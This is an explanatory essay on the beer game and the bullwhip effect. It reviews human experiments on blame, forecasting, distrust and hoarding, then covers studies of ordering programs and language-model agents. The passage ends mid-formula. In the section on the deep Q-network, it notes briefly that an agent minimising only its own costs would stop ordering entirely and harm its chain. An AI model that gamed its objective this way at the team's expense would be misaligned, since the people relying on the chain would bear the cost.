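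In the experiments by Mosekilde and colleagues, chaos appeared only when a computer applied the players' estimated rules for much longer than they had played, so it seems too strong to call the results direct experimental evidence that real people's decisions can produce chaos, as they do. A person who had been through five gluts might well start ordering differently. Chaos is also not the usual result. In *Deterministic Chaos in an Experimental Economic System* (1988), which used the investment game, Sterman found that most of the fitted rules were stable, while about 40% led to lasting cycles or chaos.

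The objection about learning is weaker when the player is a simple ordering program, because a program with a fixed alpha and beta applies the same two numbers every week it runs.

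## Whom or what did the players blame?

Unlike a fixed program, a person can look back on a glut and ask what caused it. Sterman asked his players that question as soon as the game ended, and most blamed something that hadn't happened.

### What they drew

Each session ended with a debriefing. Most players were frustrated that they hadn't been able to control the chain, and many told Sterman they felt helpless. He then asked them to sketch what customers had bought each week, which only the retailers had seen.

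Most players drew customer demand as a wave that began at 4 cases a week, peaked somewhere between 12 and 40, then dropped to between 0 and 12. Actual demand had risen from 4 cases to 8 and stayed there. Factory managers and distributors tended to draw the biggest waves, and only a small fraction of players thought demand had been roughly constant. When Sterman revealed the real figures, many were shocked and some didn't believe them.

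Most players blamed the customers for their results. They believed that customers had wanted more beer, which led the players to order more, and that customers had then stopped buying just as the beer began to arrive. Few suggested that their own orders had caused the trouble, and even fewer mentioned delays or feedback. Many said that better forecasts of customer demand would improve their results. Sterman calls this an open-loop explanation, one that traces events to outside causes and leaves out the effect of one's own decisions.

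His paper reports these answers only as "most", "many" and "few", without counts, and includes one set of drawings that he describes as typical. "Most" could mean 55% or 95%, and executives may have answered differently from undergraduates.

The drawings are also weaker evidence of blame than they look. The factory managers had seen only the distributor's orders, which climbed steeply and then collapsed. Someone had clearly been buying in waves, and customers were a natural guess. Wholesalers, who saw the smaller swings in retailers' orders, drew smaller waves, so the players may have been copying the pattern of the orders they received. The players' statements to Sterman about the cause and the remedy are better evidence.

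The timing makes their mistake easy to make. Suppose the factory runs out of beer. The distributor's orders go unfilled, its backlog grows, and it orders more. When the factory finally catches up, the distributor receives everything it ordered, has far too much, and stops ordering. The factory's own deliveries cause the collapse in orders, but to the factory manager it looks like terrible luck.

### Did they blame each other?

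People who describe the game often say that players blame their teammates. The best-known sources for this are Peter Senge's management book *The Fifth Discipline* (1990), which introduced many managers to the game, and Sterman's later accounts of teaching with it. These are experienced teachers' impressions of what usually happens, not measurements. Sterman didn't mention this blaming in his original description of the debriefings.

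Turner, Goodman and colleagues (2020), in *Results of Beer Game Trials Played by Natural Resource Managers versus Students*, similarly claim that people's "knee jerk" reaction is to blame those around them. But they collected data only on orders and stocks, which can't show whom the players blamed.

The claim may well be true, because the players sit side by side and a wholesaler does suffer when the retailer orders wildly. The game leader could easily check it by asking each player, before revealing customer demand, to divide 100 points of responsibility among the customers, their teammates, themselves and the delays.

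Blaming a teammate is closer to the truth than blaming the customers, because the swings start inside the chain. But it still leaves out the player's own orders, and it can be hard to tell which member of a team of people or AI agents caused a joint failure.

### Why better forecasts don't fix it

Sterman worries mainly that open-loop explanations lead people to work on the wrong problem. Players who blame the customers try to predict them, when they should be changing how they order.

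In the previous section's worked example, the player who ignored the supply line had a perfect forecast and still overshot. Sterman's benchmark rule did far better than his players even though its forecast was terrible, because its target made up for the forecast's error. Sterman accepts that better forecasts would probably help, but they wouldn't stop a player who ignores the supply line from ordering too much.

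Experiments have come fairly close to giving players the information they asked for. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, told everyone in the chain how customer demand was distributed, and the bullwhip effect remained. Ignorance about customers therefore can't be the whole explanation. The experiment fell slightly short of giving all four players a perfect forecast, because a wholesaler has to predict the retailer's orders rather than the customers'.

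An open-loop explanation can also reinforce itself. In *Booms, Busts, and Beer*, Sterman argues that people who ignore delays get more unpleasant surprises, which strengthen their belief that the world is unpredictable. They then focus even more on the short term and keep ignoring the delays.

He contrasts this with a shower at home, where people soon learn how far to turn the tap because the water scalds them within seconds and it's obvious who set the temperature. In business, the results of a decision may take years to appear, and by then many other things will have happened and the manager may have left. A supervisor of ordering programs could easily blame customer demand, as the players did, pay for a better model of it, and leave the supply-line weight at zero.

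### Does practice help?

The most detailed evidence on repeated play comes from a different game. In *Boom, bust, and failures to learn in experimental markets* (Paich and Sterman, 1992), 122 MIT students launched a new product in a simulated market. Each quarter for ten simulated years, they set a price and a target for production capacity, which took about a year to adjust. Word of mouth made sales grow quickly until most potential customers had bought the product, and then sales fell.

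Students could play up to five times and take as long as they liked over each decision. They kept a log of their strategy, and higher profits earned them bonus points towards their grade. Paich and Sterman compared the students' profits with those of a simple rule that extended recent sales growth into the future and made no allowance for the market filling up.

| | First run | Fifth run |
|---|---|---|
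| Average profit, as a share of the simple rule's | 13% | 63% |
| Students who beat the simple rule | under 4% | 17% |
| Capacity the students seemed to have in mind at the start (units) | about 300,000 | nearly 900,000 |
| Weight on current demand when setting capacity | 0.49 | 0.32 |

The students clearly improved, although average profits were no higher in the fifth run than in the fourth. But they got no better at handling the hardest markets, where word of mouth was strong and customers rarely needed a replacement. Instead, they learned roughly how big the market would be, built that much capacity early, and paid less attention to what customers were doing.

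They had improved their forecast. This worked because every run had the same number of potential customers, and it would be much less useful to a manager whose next product had a larger or smaller market.

In his log of the first run, one student described raising his capacity target to 500,000 units and vowing never to add more, then doing the same at 1 million and again at 1.5 million. He then raised it to 5 million, just before orders peaked. His losses eventually reached $475 million, but his profits over all his runs were still above average.

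Work experience doesn't seem to help much either. Turner and colleagues collected beer game records from 64 teams over about ten years and dropped 20 whose figures didn't match a computer reconstruction of their games. Of the remaining 44 teams, 38 came from a ranch management institute in Texas. Most of their members were agricultural or conservation professionals, typically with at least 15 years in work where decisions can take years to show results. The other six teams were mostly undergraduates.

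The average team spent $4,802, or 23.5 times Sterman's benchmark. The managers' teams averaged $4,988 and the students' $3,623, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.42). With only six student teams, a real difference in either direction could easily have gone undetected, but there is no sign that experience helped.

The two groups did differ after the shortage. Once their stock had recovered, the students' factories ordered about 5 cases a week and the managers' factories about 14, while customers were buying 8. Turner and colleagues suggest that the managers kept placing large orders because these had seemed to end the shortage. They also discuss age as an explanation. The managers' group was about 22 years older on average, so the data can't separate age from experience.

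Training and discussion can help, but apparently only together. Wu and Katok (2005), in *Learning, communication, and the bullwhip effect*, recruited 192 people, mostly business undergraduates, to play in 48 teams. They told everyone that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases a week, with each number equally likely, and showed each player's supply line on screen. Some players had no practice. Others practised for 20 weeks, either in a single role or running the whole chain by walking between four computers and placing all four orders. Everyone then had ten minutes to think about strategy alone or discuss it with their team before playing 48 weeks of the game.

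The bullwhip effect persisted even though players knew the pattern of demand and could see their supply lines. Neither practice nor a team meeting was enough to eliminate it. Orders became much steadier when players had practised running the whole chain and could then plan together.

Three of the seven teams in that group came close to a clever joint plan, in which the retailer keeps enough stock to absorb changes in customer demand and orders a steady 4 cases a week. The other three players don't need any stock, so they order nothing until theirs has run down, and then also order 4 a week. A player would need to understand the whole chain to think of this, and would need the others' agreement to make it work, because a wholesaler who stopped ordering for three weeks without warning might well alarm the distributor.

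Seven teams is a small sample, but the result fits Edali and Yasarcan's finding that the benchmark values can backfire on a manager whose teammates don't use them.

### How a wrong belief can seem to prove itself

*Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement* (Repenning and Sterman, 2002) describes how a manager who blames the wrong thing can become more certain of it over time. Repenning and Sterman studied two improvement projects in a US carmaker's electronic components division and interviewed 56 people after the projects had ended.

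When a factory misses its targets, the cause may be a poor production process or workers who aren't trying. Psychologists have found that people tend to blame the person rather than the circumstances, so managers are likely to blame the workers, and acting on that belief causes trouble. In a made-up example, a team works 40 hours a week, spending 32 on production and 8 on maintenance and improvements. It makes 10 units per hour of production, or 320 a week, and the manager wants 360.

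1. The manager decides that the workers are slacking, and puts pressure on them.
2. The workers move 4 hours from maintenance to production. They now make 360 units, and nothing has broken yet.
3. The manager sees that output rose as soon as the pressure did, and concludes that the workers had been holding back.
4. Months later, the neglected machines manage only 8.5 units an hour. The same 36 hours of production now yield 306 units, fewer than before the manager stepped in.
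5. The manager assumes that the workers are slacking again and adds more pressure. They give up their last 4 hours of maintenance and make 340 units, which looks like further proof.

Because the pressure helps immediately and does its damage later, the manager connects it only with the benefit. Repenning and Sterman call the decline in the process a capability trap and the manager's growing confidence a self-confirming attribution error. Workers form beliefs about their managers in the same way, which can lead to mutual mistrust and ever tighter controls.

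The study developed a theory from interviews in one company but did not test it. The researchers checked people's recollections against company records where they could. Because they chose to study one dramatic success and one failure, the cases can't show how common the trap is.

The successful project started from the process rather than the workers. A new manufacturing chief found that one product spent 18 days in the plant, but people or machines were adding value to it for only 0.5% of that time, so making everyone work faster could hardly have helped. Between 1988 and 1995, the division cut its average production time from about 15 days to less than one.

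Someone supervising an ordering program could easily make the same kind of error. Suppose the program from the previous section, which counts its whole supply line, runs out of stock in week 3 and proposes an order of 9.5 cases. The supervisor thinks this is far too small and changes it to 20. In week 4 the stock rises to 6 because the program's own order from week 1 has arrived. The supervisor's change looks like a success, but those 20 cases won't arrive until week 6.

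The program has counted those 20 cases, so in week 4 it proposes an order of only 3.5, even though there are 6 cases on the shelf and customers are buying 8 a week. To a supervisor who looks only at the stock, the program now seems to be under-ordering even more than before. If the supervisor lets that order through, the stock reaches 21 cases in week 6, 9 above the target, and the program gets the blame for that too.

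## Is the cause a mistake, the structure of the chain, or distrust of the other players?

Customers didn't cause the swings in Sterman's games, but researchers disagree about what did. Sterman thinks players make a mistake about delays. Other researchers have shown that managers who make no mistakes would still amplify demand in many real supply chains because of how forecasts, prices and deliveries work. Or players may understand the game well enough but not trust one another to play it properly.

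The right remedy depends on the cause. Sterman gives the example of the petrol shortage after Superstorm Sandy hit the US East Coast in 2012, when one driver joined a half-mile queue with his tank three-quarters full. A limit on purchases makes queueing less worthwhile if such drivers are calculating, but if they are panicking, it may convince them that the shortage is real and make the queue longer.

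### How sensible managers amplify demand

Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang (1997), in *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain*, make the classic case that the structure of the chain is the cause. The managers in their models do what is best for their own firms, given what they know, but their orders can still vary more than their sales, for four reasons.

- Demand forecasting. A shop that sells more than usual raises its forecast, and with it the amount it wants in stock and on order. Its next order covers both the extra sales and the higher target.
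- Order batching. If every delivery has a fixed cost, a shop that sells 4 cases a week may prefer to order 16 once every four weeks. Its supplier sees orders of 16, 0, 0 and 0, although customers never changed what they bought.
- Rationing. Suppose a supplier has 100 cases, two shops want 80 each, and the supplier divides the beer in proportion to their orders. Honest shops get 50 each. If one of them orders 160 instead, it gets 67 and the other gets 33, so both have a reason to exaggerate. Sterman calls orders for goods that nobody wants phantom orders.
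- Price changes. Buyers stock up during a discount and then order little until they have used up what they bought.

In *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains*, Lee and colleagues describe a case at Procter & Gamble. Shops' sales of Pampers fluctuated, but not excessively. When the company's logistics executives looked at the distributors' orders, they were surprised by how much the orders varied.

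### The arithmetic of a moving average

Chen, Drezner and colleagues (2000) worked out how much amplification forecasting causes in a simple chain with one retailer and one manufacturer. The retailer forecasts demand by averaging sales over the last p weeks, and waits L weeks for a delivery. It follows an order-up-to policy, a rule that orders whatever returns the inventory position to a target, and it sets the target at L weeks of forecast sales plus any safety stock. This retailer counts its whole supply line. If sales in one week don't depend on sales in another, its bullwhip ratio is still at least

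1 + 2L/p + 2L²/p²

With a four-week wait and a five-week average, the ratio is 3.88. Suppose customers buy 10 cases more than usual for a single week. The average rises by 2 cases, so the target rises by 8, and the retailer orders 18 extra: 10 to replace the beer it sold and 8 to reach the new target. Five weeks later the unusual week drops out of the average, the target falls by 8, and the retailer orders 8 fewer cases than usual. Variances depend on squares, and (18² + 8²)/10² is 3.88. (It is a minimum because a retailer that keeps revising its safety stock adds more variation.)

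The figure depends only on the ratio of L to p. Averaging over 20 weeks instead of five would reduce the figure to 1.48, and so would cutting the wait to one week. With the longer average, however, the retailer takes longer to notice a real change in demand.

Chen and colleagues extended the model to longer chains. If four stages with these settings each forecast from the orders they receive, the increases multiply, and the factory's ratio is at least 3.88⁴, or about 227. If all four forecast from customers' purchases instead, L becomes the total wait of 16 weeks, and the ratio is about 28. Sharing sales data removes most of the amplification in this model, but a good deal remains even though nobody has made a mistake.

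### Taking the sensible reasons away

The beer game excludes rationing and price changes, and players have no reason to batch orders because placing an order costs nothing. Forecasting remained a possible cause because Sterman's players didn't know what customers would buy.

Croson and Donohue removed that as well in their 2006 study. They told 44 business students at the University of Minnesota that customers would buy between 0 and 8 cases a week, with each number equally likely, and kept this written on the board throughout the game. Once players have adjusted their initial stock, the best response to such demand is to order exactly what the customer has just ordered, which is called a pass-through policy. The bullwhip ratio should then be 1 at every stage.

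A second group of 44 students played the same game, except that each screen also showed a chart of all four players' stocks and backlogs.

| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of orders, no chart | 6.9 | 10.7 | 18.6 | 47.8 | 58.0 |
| Bullwhip ratio, no chart | 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Variance of orders, with the chart | 6.9 | 10.1 | 17.0 | 23.2 | 36.4 |
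| Change in variance | – | −6% | −9% | −52% | −37% |

The customers' figure is the variance of the 48 weekly demands, which Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*, list in full. (Croson and Donohue use 5.33, which would be right if customers could buy fractions of a case.)

Without the chart, the factory's orders varied 5.4 times as much as the retailer's, compared with 5.5 times in Sterman's games. Telling all the players what to expect from customers seems to have made almost no difference to this amplification.

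The players also neglected the supply line as much as ever. An extra case in stock lowered a player's next order by 0.24 of a case on average, while an extra case on order lowered it by only 0.03. All 44 players gave less weight to beer on order than to beer in stock.

Croson and Donohue repeated this version informally with logistics professionals and got similar results from four teams. The variance of orders rose at 9 of the 12 steps up the chain, compared with 27 of 33 for the students, and 15 of the 16 professionals underweighted the supply line. The increases were smaller than the students', but many of the professionals already knew the game. The researchers excluded a fifth team because its distributor and factory manager had colluded, though that team still had the worst results.

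These experiments show that a bullwhip effect can occur without the four reasons. They don't quite show that mistakes explain the whole effect, because even a perfectly sensible wholesaler had to forecast an erratic retailer's orders.

### Does it help to see everyone's stock?

Croson and Donohue hoped the chart would stop players from neglecting the supply line, because a player who could see that the supplier had run out would understand why a delivery was late. But 42 of the 44 players still gave too little weight to beer already on order. Orders became steadier mainly at the distributor and the factory. Croson and Donohue think these players used the chart to prepare for shortages further down the chain, so a large order surprised them less. They suggest that companies start by showing the retailer's stock to the factory, and worry less about showing the factory's stock to the retailer.

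The evidence for this was weak from the start. Croson and Donohue describe their test of the overall reduction in order variance as two-tailed, but the p-value they report, 0.028, is one-tailed. The two-tailed value is 0.056.

In *A Replication Study of Operations Management Experiments in Management Science*, Davis, Flicker and colleagues (2023) included this experiment among the ten prominent ones they repeated. Katok and Hyndman ran it at the University of Texas at Dallas, and a second team did so at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

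| | Minnesota (original) | Dallas | Madison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 88 | 260 | 224 |
| Median variance of orders, no chart | 17.3 | 20.5 | 30.9 |
| Median variance of orders, with the chart | 13.2 | 17.6 | 19.8 |
| p-value | 0.056 | 0.221 | 0.048 |

The median fell at all three universities, but the drop was statistically significant only at Madison. Katok and Hyndman call the result a partial replication. Both new samples included a few players with enormous swings, which pushed the average variances into the thousands. Removing those players didn't change the conclusion.

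Croson and Donohue (2022), in *Response to Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*, point out that some of the Dallas students played from home, while everyone at Madison and Minnesota sat in a classroom. Players in the same room can see that the others have heard the same instructions, which may make them more confident in one another. This is plausible, but the two sites differed in other ways, and p-values of 0.221 and 0.048 are poor evidence that the sites responded differently to the chart.

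All three tests also treat teammates as independent observations. Madison had only 28 teams in each condition and Minnesota only 11, so the p-values overstate the evidence. The replications did not formally test the more important finding, that the swings persist when everyone knows the demand. But customers bought between 0 and 8 cases, and the median variances were 20 and 31, which leaves little doubt that the swings persist.

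### The case for distrust

A player who knows the best policy may still have a good reason not to follow it if the others won't. In *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, Croson, Donohue, Katok and Sterman (2014) use the term "coordination risk" for uncertainty about whether the other players will act sensibly.

The researchers made the game about as easy as it can be. Customers bought 4 cases every week. The researchers announced this publicly, used a quiz to check that everyone understood it, and kept the number on every screen. The chain began with no stock, no backlogs and the right amount of beer on its way. If all four players had ordered 4 cases a week, the game would have cost them nothing.

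None of the ten teams stayed close to that. Even after the researchers excluded the two most extreme teams, factories' largest weekly orders averaged 215 cases. In one of the excluded teams, a wholesaler ordered 30,000 cases in a single week.

Several players said afterwards that they knew 4 was the right number to order but doubted that their teammates did. One wholesaler "wanted to have a little extra inventory". A factory manager complained that orders had jumped from 6 to 200 and back to 4.

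A small increase in an order causes a lot of trouble in this chain because nobody has beer to spare. Suppose the retailer orders 10 cases instead of 4. The wholesaler can ship only 4, so it owes 6 and orders them from the distributor, who doesn't have them either. The factory has to brew them, and even if everyone simply passes the order on, they reach the retailer 15 weeks after it asked for them. By then the players have good reason to distrust each other, since the wholesaler looks unreliable to the retailer and the retailer looks erratic to the wholesaler.

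Croson and colleagues tried three changes, each with 40 new students. In one, they publicly explained the best rule, which is to keep stock plus supply line at 16 cases (12 for the factory) and order any shortfall. In another, they explained the rule, gave each student three computer-run partners, and told the student that the computers would follow it. In the last, they explained no rule but started every stage with 12 cases in stock.

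| | Baseline | Rule explained | Rule explained, computer partners | 12 cases in stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median standard deviation of orders | 15.7 | 5.4 | 1.7 | 3.8 |
| The same, retailers only | 3.9 | 2.5 | – | – |
| Median cost | $9,151 | $3,396 | $47 | $1,890 |
| The same, retailers only | $336 | $122 | – | – |
| Median alpha (stock-adjustment rate) | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Median beta (supply-line weight) | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
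| Players who abandoned 4 cases before anything had gone wrong | 72% | 75% | 69% | – |

These figures leave out the extreme players and teams. Including them makes the baseline look much worse but doesn't change which differences are significant.

### What changed when computers took the other seats?

The drop from 15.7 to 1.7 overstates how much of the trouble human partners caused. Wholesalers, distributors and factories with human partners receive erratic orders, whereas a person among computers receives an order for 4 cases every week. Croson and colleagues therefore compared the people who played among computers with the baseline's retailers, who also received the same order every week. In that comparison, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 1.7 (p = 0.012).

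However, the players with computer partners had also heard the rule. Retailers who heard the rule but had human partners got down to 2.5, and the difference between 2.5 and 1.7 could easily be chance (p = 0.43). With only ten such retailers, the comparison could also have missed a real effect. Nobody ran a version with computer partners and no explanation of the rule, so the experiment can't show how much the computers contributed by themselves.

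Nine of the 40 people with computer partners ordered 4 cases every week. But 69% of the players, about the same share as in the baseline, ordered a different amount before their stock, deliveries or incoming orders had changed. They had nobody to distrust, and they had just heard that ordering up to the target would minimise the cost. They still counted only about 14% of their supply line. Other experiments have found the same neglect in people who manage a stock alone, so distrust can't be its only source.

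Players seem to have reacted less strongly to shortages when their partners were computers. Their median alpha, which measures this reaction, was about half the baseline value, though the difference was only borderline significant (p = 0.067). When Croson and colleagues simulated the baseline with the median player in every seat, lowering alpha from 0.47 to 0.28 and changing nothing else reduced the factory's first peak from 16 cases to 10 and cut the team's costs by 19%.

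My reading of distrust as an amplifier would be too generous if players were reacting more gently because they knew their own weakness.

A player who ignores the supply line does best with a low alpha, meaning a weak response to gaps in inventory. The estimates give no sign that players adjust in this way. Across the experiments, alpha was almost unrelated to beta, the share of the supply line that players took into account. Most likely, players neglect goods on order regardless of who their partners are, and distrust makes that neglect more expensive by making them react more strongly.

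Extra stock also lowered costs. The median team that started with it paid $1,890, compared with $9,151 for teams that started with none. Holding 12 cases at every stage for all 48 weeks would have cost $1,152. Croson and colleagues call the extra stock coordination stock because it protects a player against colleagues' decisions rather than customers'. They compare it to leaving a bigger gap behind the car in front, so that a driver can ease off instead of braking hard. But they acknowledge that a buffer helps regardless of why orders are erratic, so its success doesn't show that distrust was the cause. It would also be a poor choice for goods that are expensive to store or spoil quickly.

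### Ordering beer that nobody wants

Sterman and Dogan (2015), in *I'm not hoarding, I'm just stocking up before the hoarders get here*, studied extreme orders in an extended version of this experiment. According to the abstract of an earlier conference version, 22% of players ordered more than 25 times what customers were buying, which meant over 100 cases in a week when demand was 4.

Sterman's original ordering rule has a fixed target and can't produce orders like these. The revised rule lets the target grow when deliveries slow down. Suppose a wholesaler wants four weeks of beer, or 16 cases, on order. If deliveries start to take eight weeks, the wholesaler wants 32 cases and orders another 16. The extra orders slow the distributor's deliveries further, which raises the wholesaler's target again.

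For about 80% of players, the revised rule was no real improvement on the original, but for the rest it explained orders much better. In the most extreme team, the original rule explained less than 5% of the variance in the wholesaler's and distributor's orders, and the revised rule explained more than 70%. In an earlier and narrower analysis, *When Less Leads to More*, Dogan and Sterman found strong evidence of the delivery-time loop for only 11 of 240 players, so the habit is uncommon, but one player who has it is enough to ruin a chain's performance.

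Phantom orders can be sensible when buyers compete for scarce goods, but players don't compete for them in this game. Sterman and Dogan suggest that stress triggers an old instinct to hoard, but this is speculation because nobody measured the players' stress.

In *What the Beer Game can teach us about hoarding toilet paper*, Sterman applied the same idea to the empty shelves of March 2020. He argued that people were using no more toilet paper than before. But people who stopped going to work probably did need more at home, which shows how hard it is to tell panic from good sense outside a laboratory.

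### When is it reasonable to discount goods on order?

If a supplier ships 80% of each order and cancels the rest, only 8 of every 10 cases ordered will arrive, so a beta of 0.8 is correct. By the same reasoning, the average beta of 0.34 in Sterman's games would be correct if players expected two-thirds of their beer never to arrive, but in the beer game all of it eventually does.

If a supplier takes eight weeks to deliver instead of four, the player needs twice as much on order and therefore a higher target, but each case on order still counts in full. Ordering the same beer again doesn't help, because the new order joins the queue behind the old one. In a real supply chain, it might help if the buyer can go to a second supplier or cancel the surplus for free.

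Distrust could justify holding a few cases in reserve, and the baseline players' targets suggest that they wanted about that much. Distrust doesn't justify counting only 8% of the supply line. Edali and Yasarcan's simulations give some support for deviating from the benchmark when colleagues are careless, but a player would need to know a lot about those colleagues to benefit.

Sterman describes a case in which ignoring the supply line does no harm. His two-year-old son asked for juice ten times without keeping track of his earlier requests, but Sterman kept track of them and brought one cup. Supply chains often have nobody who recognizes repeated orders in this way.

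### Do real industries amplify demand?

Many industries show the bullwhip effect, but not all do. Croson and colleagues report that Cachon, Randall and Schmidt (2007) found it most prevalent in wholesale industries and in industries with little seasonal variation. A firm with a predictable Christmas rush can build up stock in advance and keep its production steadier than its sales, which would hide or outweigh any amplification.

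Sterman compares US production of consumer goods from 1950 to 2013 with production of materials, which are further up the chain. The growth rate of consumer goods output had a standard deviation of 11.7% a year, and that of materials 17.6%. He calls the second figure 150% greater, but it is 50% greater. Oil and gas drilling fluctuates about three times as much as oil and gas production.

The answer also depends on how often someone measures. If a shop sells 4 cases every week and orders 8 every other week, its weekly orders vary while its sales stay constant. In four-week totals, both are always 16 cases and the bullwhip effect disappears. Chen and Lee (2011) analysed this problem in detail, according to Croson and colleagues.

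These figures can't establish the cause, because batching, neglected orders and hoarding all make purchases vary more than sales. Laboratory experiments can separate these causes, but they rely heavily on a single game. *The Behavioural Causes of Bullwhip Effect* (2021), a review of 53 academic studies, found that most used models and simulations based on the beer game. The experiments show that people can create large swings for no sensible reason, but not what share of the swings in Pampers orders came from mistakes rather than discounts and delivery charges.

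### What if machines place the orders?

If the structure of the chain is to blame, replacing the players with machines solves little. The retailer in Chen and colleagues' model could be a program. It keeps track of every order and does not distrust the manufacturer, yet its bullwhip ratio is at least 3.88. To reduce the bullwhip effect, a supervisor would have to base forecasts on a longer average, shorten delivery times or change the terms on which suppliers sell. Programs that each maximise their own firm's profit would also have the same incentive as people to exaggerate their orders in a shortage.

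If the cause is a mistake, a machine can easily correct it, because counting the whole supply line takes one line of code. Croson and Donohue credit an anonymous referee with pointing out that persistent human bias strengthens the case for automated ordering. But the correction depends on where the program's rule comes from, since a program that learned to order by imitating Sterman's players would also learn to neglect the supply line.

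Distrust should disappear among four copies of a program if each can rely on the others to follow the same rule. Programs from four different companies may have no better grounds for trust than four strangers. A person who supervises one of the programs can also bring distrust back. Most of the students with computer partners abandoned the right order at the start, although they knew the other three stages would play perfectly. A supervisor who adds a few cases to a program's order, just to be safe, would be doing the same thing.

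A chain of four programs facing constant, known demand would help separate the explanations. None of Lee and colleagues' four causes applies there, so the chain's structure alone should not make orders swing. If orders swing anyway, a supervisor could test first for a mistake, by checking whether the programs count what they have already ordered, and then for distrust, by checking whether their orders become steadier when they learn that their partners will follow the rule.

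## Do chains run by AI agents still swing?

Chains run by AI agents often still swing, though much depends on the model and its prompt. In one experiment from November 2026, small language models responded to slight changes in demand with orders that varied many times as much. In another from the same month, four recent models from Anthropic and OpenAI kept their orders steadier than customer demand, but most of them over-ordered when they received a typhoon warning. An agent can also play a game well once and then play the identical game badly.

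### Programs that learned to order

In *Computers Play the Beer Game*, Kimbrough, Wu and Zhong (2002) had programs play all four positions and used a genetic algorithm to choose their ordering rules. Each rule was to order what the customer ordered, plus or minus a fixed number of cases. The algorithm started with random sets of four rules, scored each set by the team's total cost over 35 weeks, and bred new sets from the lower-cost ones. When customer demand rose from 4 to 8 cases a week, all four programs settled within four generations on ordering exactly what the customer ordered. When demand varied randomly between 0 and 15 cases, adding one case to every order worked better than matching the customer's order, and neither game produced a bullwhip effect.

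No choice of numbers would have made these programs' orders swing more widely at each step towards the factory, because adding the same number to every order leaves the variance unchanged. The rules also ignored stock, so a program couldn't react to a shortage. Kimbrough and colleagues acknowledge that their agents searched a very simple set of rules.

In *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game*, Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues (2017) trained a neural network to play one stage of the chain, while simple formulas played the other three. The network took in its stage's recent stock, backlog, orders and deliveries, and estimated the future cost of each order it could place. It improved these estimates over as many as 60,000 practice games.

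An agent that minimises only its own costs can do a lot of harm in this game. In a common version, only the retailer pays for shortages, so the cheapest policy for any other stage is to never order anything. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues therefore added a share of the other stages' costs to the agent's score after each practice game.

The agent did especially well with partners that ordered badly. When the other three stages used Sterman's formula for human ordering and customer demand rose from 4 to 8 cases, replacing an order-up-to policy with the learning agent cut the team's costs by 65% to 81% if the agent was the retailer, wholesaler or distributor, and by 21% if it was the factory. This fits Edali and Yasarcan's finding that the textbook rule can be a poor choice for someone whose colleagues don't follow it. But the partners were formulas rather than people, and the researchers never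 put two learning agents in the same chain.

### Language models in all four seats

In *When Supply Chains Become Autonomous*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues had copies of one language model play all four roles. Each week of the game, a prompt listed a stage's costs, delays, stock, backlog, incoming order, last order placed and last delivery received, and the model replied with the number of units to order. The researchers compared the results with records from more than 100 Georgia Tech undergraduates who had played in 12 groups.

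In 2025, the researchers reported that their best set-up, which used Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, ran up costs 67% lower than the students did. In 2026, they reported that their best set-up, which used a small open model from Alibaba, cut costs by 80% compared with the students.

| | Average cost over 20 weeks | Compared with the students |
|---|---|---|
| Students | $3,207 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | $7,093 | +121% |
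| GPT-5 mini | $2,142 | −33% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $2,080 | −35% |
| Qwen-3 4B | $728 | −77% |
| Qwen-3 4B with a spending cap and shared demand data | $652 | −80% |

(The researchers' summary credits the last two results to Qwen-3 4B, but their detailed figures list them under another small model, Qwen2.5 3B.)

The newer models had an advantage over the older ones. Long and colleagues noticed that the newer models often followed an order-up-to policy, while the older ones often gave no coherent reason for their orders.

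Four very expensive games pulled up the students' average, so the comparison with students is less impressive than it looks. The 11 groups behind that average spent between $696 and $8,785. The median group spent $1,735, less than the average for GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick, and the best group spent only 7% more than the best AI set-up. But the researchers left out a twelfth group that spent $208,920, and including it would have made the students' average far worse.

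Even $652 is a high cost for this game. Sterman's benchmark rule cost $204 over 36 weeks of a very similar game, although he chose the rule's target with hindsight.

### The same game, thirty times

To test how consistent the agents were, the researchers had each model play a 25-week game 30 times, with the same customers, prompts and rules each time.

| | Mean cost | Standard deviation | Standard deviation as a share of the mean | Most expensive run |
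|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | $3,927 | $1,772 | 45% | $8,644 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | $4,026 | $2,103 | 52% | $8,912 |
| Qwen-3 4B | $1,585 | $406 | 26% | $2,847 |

Costs varied even more among the six student groups in the 25-week comparison, from $1,583 to $14,755, but those groups were made up of different people. A firm that installs one agent would probably expect it to be as consistent as one manager, but the worst game with GPT-5 mini cost more than twice the model's average.

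In any given week, the orders of Qwen-3 4B's retailer hardly differed between runs, while the wholesaler's differed more and the distributor's and factory's differed most. At each stage, the differences tended to grow as the game went on. The researchers use the term "agent bullwhip" for growth, along the chain or over time, in how much AI agents' orders differ between identical runs.

Agent bullwhip concerns variation between runs, whereas the ordinary bullwhip effect concerns variation within a run. A factory that alternates between 0 and 16 cases in the same way in every run has very variable orders but is perfectly consistent across runs. If it instead orders a steady 8 cases a week in one run and 12 in the next, its orders don't swing within either run, but a supervisor couldn't predict the second run from the first.

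### Demand or inconsistency?

In ordinary use, both demand and the agents' inconsistency make orders vary. The researchers separate them with a standard result about variances:

Variance of orders = variance caused by differences in demand + average variance between runs with the same demand

Suppose a season is equally likely to be quiet or busy. In a quiet season, a wholesaler's agent orders 4 cases in half of its runs and 8 in the other half. In a busy season, it orders 12 or 16, equally often. Its average order is 6 cases in the quiet season and 14 in the busy one, and this difference contributes a variance of 16. Within each season, every order is 2 cases above or below the average, which contributes a variance of 4. The total variance is 20, and better information about customers could not reduce the 4 that comes from variation within seasons.

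Small inconsistencies can become large ones even if every agent counts its whole supply line. The researchers analysed a chain in which each agent follows an order-up-to policy, but its target wobbles at random. If the retailer's target is one case too high this week, it orders one case too many, then one too few when the target returns to normal. The wholesaler treats both orders as information about demand, revises its forecast, and adds a wobble of its own. At each step up the chain, the variance passed on from below grows on average by a factor of at least

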